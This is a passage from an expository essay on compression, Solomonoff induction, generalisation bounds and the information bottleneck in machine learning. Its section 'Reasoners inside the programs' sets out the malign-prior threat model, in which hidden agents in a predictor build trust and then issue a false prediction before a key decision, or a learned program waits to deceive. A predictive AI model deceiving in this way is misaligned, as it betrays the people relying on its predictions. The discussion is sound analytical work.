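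In a prequential code, the sender encodes each item with a model trained on the earlier items. The receiver has already decoded those items and can train the same model, so the sender doesn't need to send it. The term "prequential", from the statistician Philip Dawid, is short for "predictive sequential".

A simple rule for predicting the coin, due to Laplace, gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The first toss has probability 1/2 and takes one bit to encode. If it lands heads, the rule gives heads 2/3 on the second toss, so another head takes 0.58 bits and a tail 1.58. After 1,000 tosses with 800 heads, the total is 726.9 bits, whatever the order of the tosses. The best fixed bias, chosen with hindsight, gives 721.9 bits. The 5-bit difference is the code's regret, and it equals the length the rule of thumb gives for describing the parameter, although the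 sender never transmitted one. The extra bits are spread over the early tosses, when the code is still learning the bias and its predictions are poor.

For a neural network, the sender and receiver start with the same pictures, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender divides the labels into blocks. The untrained network can do little better than guess, so the first block takes about 3.3 bits per label. Both sides then train the network on that block, the sender uses the trained network to encode the second block, and they repeat this for the remaining blocks. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can train an exact copy of the final network. The method needs repeated training, and the total number of bits depends on the order of the data and the training procedure as well as on the network. A network that learns slowly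 from few examples needs more bits for the early blocks.

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed in 2018 that such a code compresses the labels and the network together, according to Yang and colleagues. They argued that the total must include the description of the network, because the receiver ends up with the network. Strictly, though, every bit in the code encodes a label. Yang and colleagues partly justified the argument by proving that, when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the average regret is at least as large as a suitably defined description length of its parameters. This proof does not settle whether a network with a short description also predicts new data well.

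### The choice of language

The constant C does not depend on the length of the string. An interpreter of a million bits adds about 0.01% to the description of a gigabyte of data, but after a string of ten zeros, a constant that large can change which continuation has the shorter program. Neth imagines a "gruesome" machine on which the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter than the program for endless zeros. If the two program lengths in the earlier example are swapped, the predictor assigns a 97% probability to the next digit being a one.

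The word alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet observed it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and the two descriptions give different predictions for the next one. "Green" looks simpler, but "grue" would look simpler in a language that had it as a basic word. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states how far the constant helps. For two machines fixed in advance, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows. For any one sequence, however, the complexities on two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount.

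Defenders reply that the disagreement disappears with enough data. Each Solomonoff predictor gives every other one some positive weight, and a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics implies that two such predictors almost surely come to agree. Defenders also reply that, although nobody can compute these predictors, one can use approximations. Neth argues that the two replies do not work together. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. The theorem then no longer applies, and the two approximations may move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. One could allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that means deciding in advance that some computable sequences never occur.

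A weaker result avoids this objection. The inequality behind Solomonoff's bound holds for a mixture over any list of predictors with positive weights, so one can compute a mixture of all programs up to a certain length that answer within a certain time. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program on the list by at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is that program's weight. The guarantee is only relative to the chosen programs, so the mixture may fail on patterns that none of them predicts, and the weights still depend on the choice of language.

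Solomonoff long looked for an objective universal machine but eventually accepted that the choice is subjective and depends on prior information. MDL involves the same kind of choice. The coin example gave every five-digit bias the same code length. A statistician who reserved a one-bit codeword for 0.8 would report a total of 723 bits, but this would be justified only with a reason, independent of the data, to expect that bias.

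### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Solomonoff's theory appears to prove this advice sound, since its predictor favours strings with short programs and provably converges on the truth. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) described the choice of prior as unique and universal, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) concluded that the theory solves the problem of inductive inference.

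Sterkenburg thinks the proof is circular. By a theorem of Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, the predictors that come from random programs are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all "effective" sources, those whose probabilities an algorithm can at least approximate from below, with weights that an algorithm can approximate in the same way. So the statement that the predictor favours short programs can be replaced by the statement that it assumes an effective source. The argument for Occam's razor then becomes:

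1. These predictors assume that the source is effective.
2. They are reliable if the source is effective.

Its conclusion is that a predictor that makes an assumption is reliable when the assumption holds. In general, a Bayesian mixture over a countable list of hypotheses is reliable when the list includes the true one, whatever positive weights the hypotheses have. If someone cut the weight of the endless-zeros program by a factor of 1,000, the mixture would still learn to predict zeros, and the limit on its total error would rise by only about 10 bits.

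The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so in an infinite list most hypotheses must have tiny weights. Since long programs far outnumber short ones, a typical long program has to get less weight. Defenders of the preference for short programs can cite this, but it is true of every prior. As Sterkenburg remarks, any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so any predictor favours simplicity in some sense. Rathmanner and Hutter combine Occam's principle with one they trace to Epicurus, which is to keep every hypothesis consistent with the data. The guarantee of eventual success comes from keeping them all. Preferring short programs reduces the number of errors on the way if the true source has a short program in the chosen language, but the mathematics does not show that it has one.

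The assumption of a computable source also needs a defence. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature, as far as anyone knows, does not face the computational limits that statisticians do. In 2016 Sterkenburg suggested a better reading, in which the limit applies to the methods people can design rather than to nature. The bound on excess loss holds for every sequence, computable or not, so Solomonoff's predictor would do about as well as any method people could build.

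By 2026 Sterkenburg no longer thought this worked, because nobody could use the predictor itself. An algorithm can approach its predictions in the limit, but a longer calculation may be further from the right value than a shorter one, and no computable substitute keeps the guarantee for all computable sequences. Solomonoff proposed treating the predictor as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that every computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine, so the proposal does not favour one method over another. It is more useful to ask which kinds of pattern an actual learner tends to assume, and for what data those assumptions are appropriate. The criticism does not apply directly to MDL, which is not meant to cover all computable sources.

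### Reasoners inside the programs

Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length but not its running time. A short program that simulates a universe to obtain one sequence therefore outweighs a longer program that calculates the sequence directly. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that this could make the predictions untrustworthy, because some of the simulated universes might contain intelligent beings with a stake in the predictions.

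Xu notes that the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit into a few bytes, and that adding a starting pattern and a method for reading off an output brings the total to about 16 bytes. Xu estimates that a program for a universe that could give rise to intelligent life would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes, which is small compared with the million or more bytes of observations that surround an important decision. Intelligent beings in such a universe might discover that its laws are simple and infer that it carries weight in someone's predictions. They could then simulate that person's world, output correct data for years, and output something false just before a decision that matters to them. The plan would not lengthen the program, because the beings would work it out themselves.

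The bound on total error offers only partial protection. A program drops out of the mixture once it outputs a false bit, but the error may already have caused harm. A prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to the total error, so a limit of 500 bits allows 25 such errors, all of which could affect important decisions.

Another objection is that beings in different universes want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that a single simple universe may dominate any given prediction, or that the beings could leave each decision to one universe picked at random. The beings would also have to know which part of their world someone else reads as output, and it is unclear what evidence they could have of that. Xu suggests that they would send the same message through all the simplest channels. They may also lack the computing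 power to work out what the predictor will do. A later post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, prompted a discussion of whether beings with limited computers could understand an uncomputable predictor well enough to steer it. One participant answered that methods requiring less computation exist for nearly every problem.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how a former sceptic came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's predictor does not assume that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts. Its data could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a sensor on an inhabited planet, so a program needs extra bits to specify the planet. A program that simulates another universe, whose inhabitants in turn simulate only places where someone makes decisions, can leave out most of those bits. The post concludes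 that the argument is not obviously flawed but requires a lot of the other universe, which must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain inhabitants who care about influencing worlds they can never reach. Its author guesses that the predictor is probably not malign in practice.

Any real system will also have a limit on running time, which excludes programs that simulate whole universes. In the comments on that post, one reader objected that a search over enough fast programs could still find one that is itself a learner with its own goals, and that a limit on total error would not stop that program from waiting for the right moment to make a false prediction.

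## Whether shorter descriptions generalise better

A rule may fit its training examples by luck and then fail on new ones. Short rules are less likely to fit by luck because there are few of them. The Occam bound turns this into a guarantee. It is the main theoretical link between compression and generalisation, which means doing well on examples that were not in the training set.

### The Occam bound

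Suppose n examples come independently from one source, and a rule, such as a trained classifier, gets a share p of that source's examples wrong. It gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). A rule with a 1% error rate gets all 1,000 examples right about once in 23,000 tries.

A learner chooses among many rules, and one of the bad ones may get lucky. So fix a code for rules before seeing the data. At most 2^k rules have descriptions of k bits, and the chance that any of them has an error above ε and still fits all the examples is at most 2^k e^(−nε). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-bit rule that fits all n examples has an error of at most

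(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, prove a version of the bound that covers rules of all lengths at once. They give each rule a share 2^(−length) of the risk δ, and by Kraft's inequality the shares add up to at most δ. The bound holds however the learner searches, and for however long, because only the length of the rule it ends up with enters the bound.

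With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit rule that fits them all has an error of at most 0.7%. If the rule gets some training examples wrong, its true error exceeds its training error by at most the square root of (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n), which is 5.9 percentage points here. For a network with a million 32-bit weights that fits all the examples, k is 32 million and the first bound comes to about 222, or 22,000%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

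### Networks that can memorise

Large networks generalise even though they can also fit their training data without generalising. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. The networks learned every training label but did no better than chance on new pictures. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels got most new pictures right. A theory that considers only what a network could learn can't explain this difference.

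The Occam bound can differ between a network trained on random labels and one trained on true labels, because it depends on the rule that training produced. Listing 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and almost certainly no rule that reproduces them has a much shorter description. The bound is then at least ln 10, or 2.3, so it guarantees nothing, as it should. A network that has learned the true labels may have a much shorter description, but someone has to find that description before the bound can benefit from it.

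### What there is to compress

Describing one setting of the weights exactly wastes bits if many settings work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this waste. Before seeing the data, the statistician chooses a probability distribution P over settings, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution Q, concentrated on settings that work, and the network predicts with a setting drawn at random from Q. The description length in the bound becomes the KL divergence D(Q‖P). Suppose P is spread evenly over 1,024 settings, of which 64 work equally well. Naming one of them takes 10 bits, but D(Q‖P) is log2(1,024/64), or 4 bits. The sender gets the other 6 bits back, because the free choice among the 64 can carry part of some other message. In the form that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That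 They Can Explain Generalization*, give, the average error under Q exceeds the average training error by at most

√( (D(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

with the divergence in bits. If Q is a single setting and P gives it a probability of 2^(−k), the divergence is k bits, and this is nearly the Occam bound again.

The weights may also take many bits to write down but contain little information about the particular examples in the training set. This information is measured by I(S;W), the mutual information between the training set S and the weights W. Xu and Raginsky showed in 2017 that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the average gap between training and test loss is at most the square root of (I(S;W) ln 2)/(2n). This bound is zero for a learner that ignores its data and too large to be useful for one that stores its whole training set. It is in effect a PAC-Bayes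 bound whose prior is the average result of training over all possible training sets, which is unknown. The mutual information can also be infinite if training is deterministic and the weights are continuous. A later version therefore picks the training set at random from a pool twice its size, and counts only the information the weights contain about which examples were picked. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, note that such bounds either hold only on average or need the additional labelled examples.

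Some researchers look at the network's representations instead. The information bottleneck, for example, favours representations that keep only information relevant to the target. This can't guarantee generalisation by itself. An encoder (the part of the network that turns an input into a representation) could look up each CIFAR-10 training picture in a stored table and output its label. The representation would hold at most 3.3 bits, but the encoder would contain the whole training set. A recent generalisation bound based on representations therefore includes a penalty for how much the encoder depends on the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that this penalty can't exceed the description length of the weights, so even here the weights have to be compressible.

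### Bounds with numbers

Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it guarantees better accuracy than guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported such a bound for ImageNet, a set of pictures in 1,000 categories, but called its bounds "far from tight". Lotfi and colleagues improved on it by making the network compressible during training. They fixed the starting weights and a random matrix in advance and trained only a short list of numbers, which the matrix converts into changes to all the weights. They rounded those numbers to a few levels and compressed them with arithmetic coding. The receiver can regenerate the matrix, so only the short list counts towards the description length.

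Guaranteed maximum error in per cent, lower being better:

| Data | Guessing | Best earlier bound | Lotfi and colleagues | The same, with the prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 90 | 49.1 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

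Lotfi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the much better figures in the last column. Fitting the prior to part of the data means training a network on that part, and they got guarantees about as good by simply testing that network on the rest of the data. These figures therefore amount to a test score, and compression contributes little to them. The bounds in the fourth column do depend on compression, and they change as one would hope. When the researchers shuffled the pictures' pixels, the networks became harder to compress and the bound rose. Starting from a network already trained on other pictures made them easier to compress, and the bound fell.

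These guarantees hold for the compressed network, which usually performs worse than an ordinary one. To get a guarantee for an unaltered network, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the error of a compressed stand-in and added a bound on how often the two networks disagree, measured on unlabelled pictures. Their original CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 5.8%. The stand-in took about 30 bytes and had a test error of 15%, with a guaranteed error of at most 20.2%. Adding the disagreement bound gave a guarantee of 35.1% for the original network. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave about 10^21%. But the 30 bytes describe only changes to a network already trained on half of the data, and the researchers admit that these changes improved it little, if at all.

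Generalisation bounds for language models were at first barely better than the loss from guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by how many features it uses from a dictionary of internal patterns, instead of by its parameters. For OpenAI's early model GPT-2 Small, the resulting upper bound on loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly and a measured loss of 7.37. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

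Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got much closer by bounding only what additional training changes. They trained Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on problems whose answers a program can check. They first trained a version with many adjustable numbers, then trained a second version with only 3,984 to imitate it. After rounding each number to one of five levels, they could write the whole update in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, under a kilobyte. The small version kept 84–97% of the larger one's accuracy.

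For mathematics, the update took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems, so the square-root formula gives a maximum gap of 7.7 percentage points. Allowing for the randomness of the model's answers and for testing it on a sample of 4,096 of the problems raises the maximum to about 11 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

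Zhu and colleagues don't count the bits of the original model, which is valid if the model is independent of the training problems. That independence is doubtful, because the problems come from public collections older than the model. A test on 4,096 fresh problems would also give a guarantee to within about 2 points, without any compression. Compression bounds are therefore worse than a test set for certifying that a model generalises, and the case for them is that they might explain why it does.

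Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that most such measures explain much. Switching the training algorithm or changing its step size barely affected the test error of an image network, but changed one popular measure based on the size of the weights by several orders of magnitude. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn. They also argue that both components of Lotfi and colleagues' bound fail. The measure that did best in their tests is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. The logarithm of one over that probability is a code length for the labels, so this too is a measure of compression, although it does not account for how training proceeds.

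### Regret and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues measure a network's complexity by its regret, which is the prequential code length of the training labels, in bits, minus their code length under the final network. Computing it requires only the training run.

They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, the batch size, the random seed and the strength of a penalty on large weights. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An estimate of I(S;W) had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors, and they attribute these low figures to the difficulty of estimating I(S;W). On 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the regret again had correlations above 0.9, apart from three networks that had barely learned their training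 data.

A correlation does not show that a short description causes a small gap, because something else, such as a stronger penalty on large weights, might reduce both. The regret is also not independent of the gap it is used to predict. The code divides the training data into up to 40 blocks of growing size, and the last block holds about an eighth of the pictures. To encode that block, a network trained on the other seven-eighths has to predict labels it has not seen. This amounts to a validation test, so the result is probably related to performance on the test set.

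Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee in terms of the regret, but as stated it is too weak to use, so the evidence for the regret is the correlation. Their proof counts the split of examples into training and test sets as part of the description, so it can rule out only events with a probability below 1/N, where N is the number of possible splits. In the worst case, a network is right on every training picture and wrong on every test picture. A random split produces this with a probability of exactly 1/N, so the theorem never excludes a test error of 100%, however small the regret.

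Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length as the length of the prequential code minus n times the final model's average loss on new examples. The regret subtracts the loss on the training examples instead, and the difference matters when a network memorises. With random CIFAR-10 labels, the prequential code takes about 3.3 bits per label. A network that memorises them all has almost no training loss, so its regret is about 3.3 bits per label. Its loss on new pictures is at least 3.3 bits, so its excess description length is zero or less. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess description length is not negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data. It measures how much the model has learned that carries over to new examples, but calculating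 it requires a test set, so it cannot predict test results.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved the first of the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner does equally well on inputs it has not seen. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen three of the labels. Sixteen rules were possible at the start, and the two that remain differ only on the fourth input. If those two are equally likely, choosing the shorter one works no better than choosing the longer one.

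The Occam bound is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If all rules are equally likely, the labels are random, and a learner would almost never find a short rule that fits them. The chance that some 1,000-bit rule fits 100,000 random yes-or-no labels is at most 2^(−99,000). The bound applies to any short rule that fits, but doesn't assume that one exists. The no-free-lunch theorems show that the success of short rules depends on the data. Real pictures allow short descriptions of what distinguishes a cat from a truck, but no theorem about learning guarantees this.

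### The choice of code

The counting argument holds only if the statistician fixes the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could give a one-bit codeword to whichever rule happened to fit. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of rounding their numbers and reported the best, so to meet this requirement they added 4 bits to every description to identify the choice.

A poor choice of code weakens the bound, often only slightly, but does not make it false. Replacing a class of rules with one a million times as large adds only 20 bits to the length of each rule. The choice matters more when data are scarce. For example, a 50-token prompt for a language model might be tuned on 500 examples. If the code gives all 50,000 possible tokens the same length, the prompt takes about 780 bits, and the gap is guaranteed only to be at most 74 percentage points. A code based on a language model might use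 4 bits per token, because it gives ordinary sentences shorter descriptions, and the limit would fall to 38 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) recommends more informative priors when there are few examples.

The objection weakens the explanation more than it weakens the bound. Every rule is short in some code, as Sterkenburg pointed out about predictors, so a short description does not explain why a network generalises unless we can also say why that code suits the data.

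### When memorising helps

The bound limits the error of short rules but doesn't imply that long ones do badly. The nearest-neighbour classifier that compares texts with gzip keeps its entire training set and can still classify new texts. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorising may even be necessary to generalise well. In many datasets, a large share of the examples are rare cases that appear only once, such as the only photograph of an unusual breed of dog. A learner can't distinguish examples that are noise from those that are the only evidence of something real. If enough of them are real, storing them all will give better results on new data than discarding them.

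Recording which 5,000 of 100,000 examples are exceptions, and which of ten labels each has, takes about 45,000 bits. This adds 31 percentage points to the Occam bound, even though the network may make very few errors.

Defenders of compression can reply that the bits to count are those for the data, not those for the model. If storing rare cases improves predictions, it shortens the prequential code, however large the stored table becomes. They can then still connect learning with compression, but they can no longer claim that the better of two models is the one with the shorter description.

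### Data from a new source

The bound applies only if old and new examples come from the same source. If they don't, preferring short rules can do harm. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives the example of a learner that must recognise strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If it has seen only strings of up to four digits, the rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits perfectly. This rule may be shorter than the correct one, but it rejects every longer string that it should accept.

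The same paper reports an experiment with small neural networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One network was given the complete record of the calculation so far, and the other only the subproblem it was working on. The researchers planted six different shortcuts in the complete records, such as an earlier value that always equalled the final answer during training. On new expressions from the same source, the network with the complete record scored at least 99.7% in all six cases. When the shortcut no longer matched the answer, its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the answer the shortcut predicted 70–99% of the time. The network given only the subproblem could not use the shortcuts and scored between 86% and 99.7%.

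The models that Zhu and colleagues trained also varied a good deal in how well they did outside their own subject. Training on mathematics helped with every other subject, and the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. After training on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the original model's accuracy. These guarantees required labelled problems from the new subject, which serve as an ordinary test set, so the description length drops out of the formula.

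## Representations that keep only relevant information

The codes described so far return the original data exactly, but the formats used for most photographs and music do not. Conklin (2026), in *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photo that would take up about 25 megabytes as a plain list of colour values and takes up 3 as a JPEG. JPEG discards fine variations in colour that people hardly notice, and MP3 discards sounds outside the range of human hearing. This is called lossy compression, and what it can safely discard depends on who receives the file. An MP3 recording of bats would be of little use to a biologist, because most bat calls are too high for people to hear.

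The claim that good representations are compressed refers to lossy compression, so it matters which information about the input X a representation Z discards.

### Rate and distortion

Shannon also worked out how far lossy compression can go. A distortion function gives a penalty for having z in place of x. The rate is I(X;Z), the number of bits that Z keeps about X. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which the average penalty stays at or below D:

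R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all ways of computing Z from X with average distortion ≤ D

Suppose a sender has 1,000 fair coin tosses and the receiver will accept 10% of them wrong. The sender could transmit 800 tosses, which takes 800 bits, and let the receiver guess the other 200, getting about 100 wrong. The theoretical minimum is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per toss, or about 531 bits in all. A codebook can let one stored sequence stand for every sequence that differs from it in at most 100 places, and there are about 2^469 of those. Covering all 2^1000 possible sequences therefore takes about 2^531 stored ones, and identifying one of them takes about 531 bits.

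Counting wrong tosses is a reasonable penalty for coins, but nobody knows the right penalty for speech, because it depends on which features of the sound the listener uses. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) pointed out that rate-distortion theory takes the penalty, called the distortion function, as given, so choosing it arbitrarily means deciding arbitrarily what is relevant.

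### The information bottleneck

Their solution was to let a second variable, the target Y, determine what is relevant. The representation Z depends on X alone, and the best one minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term penalizes information kept about the input X, and the second rewards information about the target Y. The number β sets how many bits about X are worth storing to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0 nothing is worth storing, so every input gets the same representation. As β grows, finer distinctions between inputs become worth keeping.

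By the data processing inequality, Z can't carry more information about Y than X does. A representation is sufficient if it carries just as much, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal sufficient if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z).

A mail filter, for example, might receive four equally common kinds of message, where Y is whether the message is spam. Prize offers and invoices from strangers are each spam 90% of the time, newsletters 20% and personal letters never.

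| Representation | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | Best when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 0 | 0 | below 1.9 |
| Offers and invoices / newsletters and letters | 1 | 0.531 | 1.9 to 9.3 |
| Offers and invoices / newsletters / letters | 1.5 | 0.585 | above 9.3 |
| All four kinds separate | 2 | 0.585 | never |

The three-group representation is minimal sufficient. Offers and invoices are equally likely to be spam, so a filter that tells them apart stores an extra half bit that doesn't help it predict spam. Separating newsletters from letters also takes half a bit but adds only 0.054 bits of information about spam, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 0.5/0.054, or about 9.3. The table covers only representations that put each kind of message in a single group. An optimal representation may also assign messages to groups at random, which allows a continuous range of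 trade-offs between compression and information about spam.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the right distortion function follows from the choice of Y. The penalty for putting x in group z is the KL divergence between the probabilities of Y given x and those given z. If the filter merges newsletters and letters into a group that is spam 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.064 bits for a newsletter and 0.152 for a letter. Each makes up a quarter of the mail, so the average loss is the 0.054 bits in the table. An algorithm can find good groups by starting with a guess and alternately updating the assignments and the groups' probabilities, but it may not find the best ones.

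In realistic data, few inputs imply exactly the same probabilities for Y, so a sufficient representation can merge very few of them. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, explains that the trade-off was introduced because exact minimal sufficient statistics are rare.

The formula does not supply Y, so someone has to choose it before "relevant" means anything. For a recording of speech, the target might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and a representation ideal for one may be useless for the other. Suppose that 90% of the invoices and letters in the example have attachments, compared with 10% of the offers and newsletters. Then half the items in each of the filter's two groups have attachments, so the filter's representation carries no information about attachments, while the four original kinds carry 0.53 bits.

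### The dispute over a compression phase

For a network that classifies pictures, the category is an obvious target, Y. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed treating each layer of such a network as a representation, Z, of the picture, X. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information about the category that one layer loses can't reappear later. A good layer therefore loses only information that is irrelevant to the category. They proposed plotting each layer on an "information plane", with I(X;Z) on one axis and I(Z;Y) on the other, and comparing it with the best achievable trade-off between the two.

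They also argued that compression is necessary for generalisation. A representation that keeps I bits about its input behaves roughly as if it had 2^I possible values. Their bound on the error is proportional to this number divided by the square root of the number of examples, so each additional bit requires four times as much data to keep the same bound.

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby then measured a network during training in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Its layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and it was trained to answer yes or no for each of 4,096 equally likely input patterns. To calculate mutual information, they divided each unit's output into 30 bins. At first the layers gained information about both input and target. Once the training error was small, the layers lost information about the input over a much longer phase. This compression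 was surprising because the training objective does not reward it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code, then changed the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. The original network used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. They replaced it with the more common ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and with other ways of estimating the information.

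A single unit shows why. Suppose it multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh, and its output is then sorted into 30 bins between −1 and 1. With a weight of 0.1, the outputs cluster around zero, and the bin gives about 2.6 bits of information about the input. With a weight of 1, the outputs spread over all the bins, and the bin gives about 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the bin gives little more than the input's sign, or just over one bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU unit's output doesn't level off for positive inputs, so its measured information keeps rising.

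The bins were used only to measure the network. Without them, a continuous unit that computes its output exactly generally has infinite mutual information with a continuous input. With a finite list of inputs, such as the 4,096 patterns, the true mutual information is a constant 12 bits as long as no two patterns produce exactly the same activity. The bins therefore determine the measured result. Doubling a linear layer's output and halving the weights applied to it leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the information measured with bins of fixed width rises by about one bit per unit.

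Saxe and colleagues also disputed the other parts of the theory. Training on all the examples at once, which removes the noise, produced about the same compression in tanh networks. In linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly, they found no compression during training, and compression did not determine whether a network generalised. Much as the original intuition suggested, hidden layers did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but this happened while the network was fitting the data, and the total information about the input could still rise.

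According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a response defending the theory on the public review site said of the critics, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) gave the defenders some support. Using bins that adapted to each network's activity, it found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't level off as tanh does. But the amount of compression varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Penalising large weights increased compression. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, describes a similar result by another group, in which a ReLU network compressed only when training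 included such a penalty.

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall in the binned estimates of mutual information to geometric clustering, in which training moves the activity for inputs of the same category close together, so that more of it lands in the same bins. Clustering is real and may be useful, but it concerns distances, and mutual information does not depend on distances. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) conclude in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that compression is not inherent to the way networks learn.

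According to a review cited in *Information Bottleneck*, six studies had found a compression phase by 2020, six had not, and nine had mixed results. The fairest reading of the critics' experiments, given in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), is that they rule out a universal, separate compression phase but not compression altogether.

Another objection would hold even with perfect measurements. Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed an encoder that, like the stored table of CIFAR-10 labels, only memorises its training set and still looks compressed. The usual criterion assumes that the encoder does not depend on the training data. Yang and colleagues show that when the encoder is learned from those data, the information that the representations carry about the training inputs is at most the bottleneck term for a fixed encoder plus the information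 that the encoder itself contains about those inputs. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues added a penalty on the information in the encoder and obtained the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the bottleneck.

### Compression during the training of language models

Training a language model also suggests a target, the text that comes next. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) took X to be the preceding text and Y the following text, and measured how much information the internal vectors of large models contain about each. The older binning method would have needed far too much memory, so they used a softer version of it.

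They run 10,000 samples of web text through a model and scale every internal vector to the same length, so only its direction matters. They then draw 100 random directions and divide each vector among them, giving larger shares to closer directions. The average shares in a layer form a probability distribution. They divide its entropy by the maximum possible, log2 100 or 6.6 bits, to get a number between 0 and 1, and average this over layers to get H(Z). Next they repeat the calculation separately for the vectors of each token, such as "the". I(X;Z) is H(Z) minus the average of these entropies, weighted by how common each token is. It is high if each token's vectors point in similar directions that differ from those of other tokens. Grouping the vectors by the next token instead gives I(Z;Y).

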